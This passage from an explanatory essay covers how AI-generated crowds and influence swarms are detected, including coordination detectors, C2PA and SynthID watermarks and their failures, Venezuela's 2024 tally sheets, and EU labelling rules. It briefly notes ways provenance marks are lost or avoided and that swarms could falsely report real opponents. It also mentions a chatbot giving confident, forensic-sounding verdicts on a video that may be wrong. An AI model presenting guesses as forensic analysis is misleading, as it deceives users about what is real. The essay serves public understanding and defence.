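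To catch most of the quiet campaigns, the detector would have to flag many innocent channels. When set to catch 80 percent of the planted channels in one quiet campaign, it wrongly flagged 30 percent of the "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some of the groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The rates probably differ because some outlets constantly relay the same sources. A regime's sincere supporters often do the same, so a detector could mistake real support for a campaign. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and shared identities can also align what people post.

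Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test inside a simulated Telegram whose ordinary channels were also run by a language model. Every detector failed, because the ordinary channels' posts were about 40 times more alike than posts in real channels. If many real people start writing their posts with AI, campaigns may become harder to find for the same reason. Detection also can't show whether participants are willing. For example, linking the accounts of state employees wouldn't show whether they had a choice.

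### Records and watermarks in images

People often can't spot a good fake by eye, but a checker can look for a record of how the file was made. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes two kinds of record that the company now attaches to images. One is signed information that travels with the file, follows a shared standard called C2PA, and can list who made the picture and how they edited it. The other is SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind and embedded in the image itself.

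Taking a screenshot can remove the signed information, as can uploading the file to a website that strips it. The watermark is more durable, but EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that it can fail after heavy compression or editing, and that it did fail on a photograph of a screen showing a generated image. Meta uses a different watermark, and Reuters found in July that Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after cropping. Each company's detector covers mainly its own products. Nvidia's detector instead looks for statistical traces in videos from many generators, but EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demonstration version.

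A missing watermark is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose half of 100 pictures are fake and 30 of those 50 carry a watermark that the checker's tools can read. Of the 70 pictures without a readable watermark, 20, or 29 percent, are still fake. A missing watermark is no evidence at all if propagandists choose software that leaves no mark, such as an open model run on their own computers.

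A watermark is strong evidence that AI was used to make or edit a picture, but not that the crowd is fake. SynthID also marks real pictures that someone has edited with Google's AI tools, perhaps only to remove a lamp post. A critic could run a genuine photograph of a rally through an AI editor and then present the watermark as proof that the rally never happened.

When asked whether a picture is fake, Gemini can check for the SynthID watermark, according to EBU Spotlight, and its answer then depends on whether the file contains it. A general chatbot that makes no such check can judge only by the picture's appearance, as a human viewer would, and can mistake blur or compression in a real photograph for signs of fabrication. Its explanation may sound like forensic analysis, as Grok's answer about the Ilam video did, whether or not its guess is right.

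### Votes: Venezuela in 2024

Outsiders can check an election more precisely than a rally if they can get the count from each polling station. Venezuela's voting machines made this possible. Caracas Chronicles' *Falsifying Vote Tallies is Very Hard. Here's Why* (2024) explains that voters gave a fingerprint, chose a candidate on a screen and received a paper slip to confirm the choice. When voting ended, each machine sent its count to the electoral council and printed it on a tally sheet, and party agents had a right to copies.

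After the presidential election of 28 July 2024, Venezuela's electoral council announced national totals but published no results by polling station. MOE (2024), a Colombian election observation group, records the final official figures. The opposition collected its agents' copies of the tally sheets, put photographs of them online and claimed victory for its candidate, Edmundo González. By 1 August it had published sheets from 81.7 percent of polling stations. The Carter Center compared the two sets of figures, then calculated Maduro's best possible result by assuming that every registered voter at the missing stations had voted for him.

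| | Maduro | González |
|---|---|---|
| Official result | 6,408,844 | 5,326,104 |
| Published tally sheets | 3,241,461 | 7,156,462 |
| Sheets plus every registered voter at the missing stations for Maduro | 6,818,005 | 7,156,462 |

González still wins in the last row, by 338,457 votes. Even without assumptions about the missing stations, the sheets contradict the official result, because they show 1.8 million more votes for him than the council reported for him nationwide.

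The argument depends on the sheets being genuine. Maduro and his campaign manager objected that the sheets lacked signatures, and the government alleged a massive forgery. Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis (2024) reported in *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results* that the Associated Press had decoded the QR codes on almost 24,000 images and found a similar lead for González, but could not verify that the sheets were authentic. They also noted that soldiers, police and ruling-party loyalists had kept some opposition agents from signing sheets or obtaining copies. According to VOA, The Guardian documented a case in which a soldier locked an observer in a bathroom until the polling station closed, and an official then secretly gave the observer the sheet.

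Other evidence supports the sheets. The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) found every security feature on the small sample it reviewed, though the panel did not check the vote totals. The Carter Center examined original copies, which had the right paper, signatures and digital codes. It also compared the opposition's data with photographs from 100 randomly chosen stations and found no errors. The photographs varied in quality, as one would expect from thousands of people using their own phones, and the results matched those in videos posted on election night.

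An image generator could now imitate a tally sheet, but forging a consistent set of more than 24,000 would be much harder because other people hold copies. The ruling party had its own agents at polling stations, and the council had the originals, yet neither published sheets to contradict the opposition's. The council also cancelled three audits, including one that would have compared a random sample of machines' memories with the printed sheets and paper slips.

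Tally sheets record what the machines counted, but not how freely people voted. Outside voting centres, ruling-party workers at "red points" wrote down who had voted, and the government had barred the opposition's most popular politician, María Corina Machado, from running. Both favoured Maduro, so his real support may have been below the 30.4 percent on the sheets. The sheets also could not show whether the security forces would obey him. The supreme court upheld the official result, González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro remained in office until the United States captured him.

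### What the rules require

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* recommends that platforms monitor continuously for coordination and publish audits of the results. Users could turn on "AI shields" to label or hide posts that probably came from a swarm. Researchers and civil society groups would share evidence through an "AI Influence Observatory", and platforms would stop paying for synthetic engagement. The aim is to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, since attackers will adapt to any detector.

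Some of the proposals could backfire. Swarms could falsely report real opponents to make the shields hide them. Requiring users to prove they are human could expose dissidents, so the article suggests letting people verify themselves but post anonymously. It also recommends testing detectors on simulated social networks, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis's experiment shows that simulated users can be too alike for such tests to be very informative.

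The European Union's AI Act has required AI companies to mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Cobalt. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that this grace period has ended. Companies that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, notes that organisations using AI, as well as those making it, have duties when content looks authentic but isn't.

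The rules don't cover all uses of AI. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists exemptions for tools that only assist with editing and for systems that the law authorises for detecting crime. It adds that the EU is still working on common technical standards. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, says that content already in circulation before August needs no mark and that national regulators may interpret the duties differently.

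A mark helps ordinary viewers only if platforms read it and show a label. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested this in March 2026 by posting more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67 percent, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. One cause is that platforms look for different signals. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, found that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because Meta stores the information in a field the others don't check. Indicator's test predates the EU duties, so platforms may have improved since.

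### When the state is the producer

These rules work best on companies that regulators can fine. A government that generates crowds on its own computers can leave out the watermark, broadcast the result on state television and tell domestic platforms not to label it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* says that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of manipulation and may not want to restrict tools that help them. It also warns that governments could selectively use badly designed rules against platforms. A state that required coordination detectors could cite their false positives as evidence that a genuine protest movement was a swarm.

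Foreign platforms can still remove a government's fake accounts, but this matters little where the state blocks those platforms. The checks that have exposed false official claims relied mostly on evidence the state didn't fully control, such as satellite pictures, phone footage and party agents' copies of tally sheets. In Venezuela and Belarus, the sheets came from the state's own election procedures. A government that wants to avoid this kind of exposure could stop printing tally sheets or, like Tanzania's, keep its main rivals off the ballot.

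Regimes might also respond to distrust of pictures by staging more events that foreign reporters can attend. In 2026, Iran gave foreign journalists a tour in February and hosted 500 invited influencers at Khamenei's funeral, but there is no good reason to think distrust of synthetic pictures prompted the invitations. Governments were holding large rallies and inviting foreign guests long before generative AI, and Iran had just faced mass protests and then a war. Beacken and colleagues' interviews also suggest that elites who adopt AI mostly keep their older methods.

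Researchers could look for such a shift by counting how often governments opened rallies to foreign reporters before and after convincing video generators became widely available. If exposing fakes matters, the increase should be larger where audiences had caught the government using them. The count would need to separate reporters who could walk around and talk to anyone from those on guided tours, where organisers can control much of what reporters see by choosing the route, guests and interviews.
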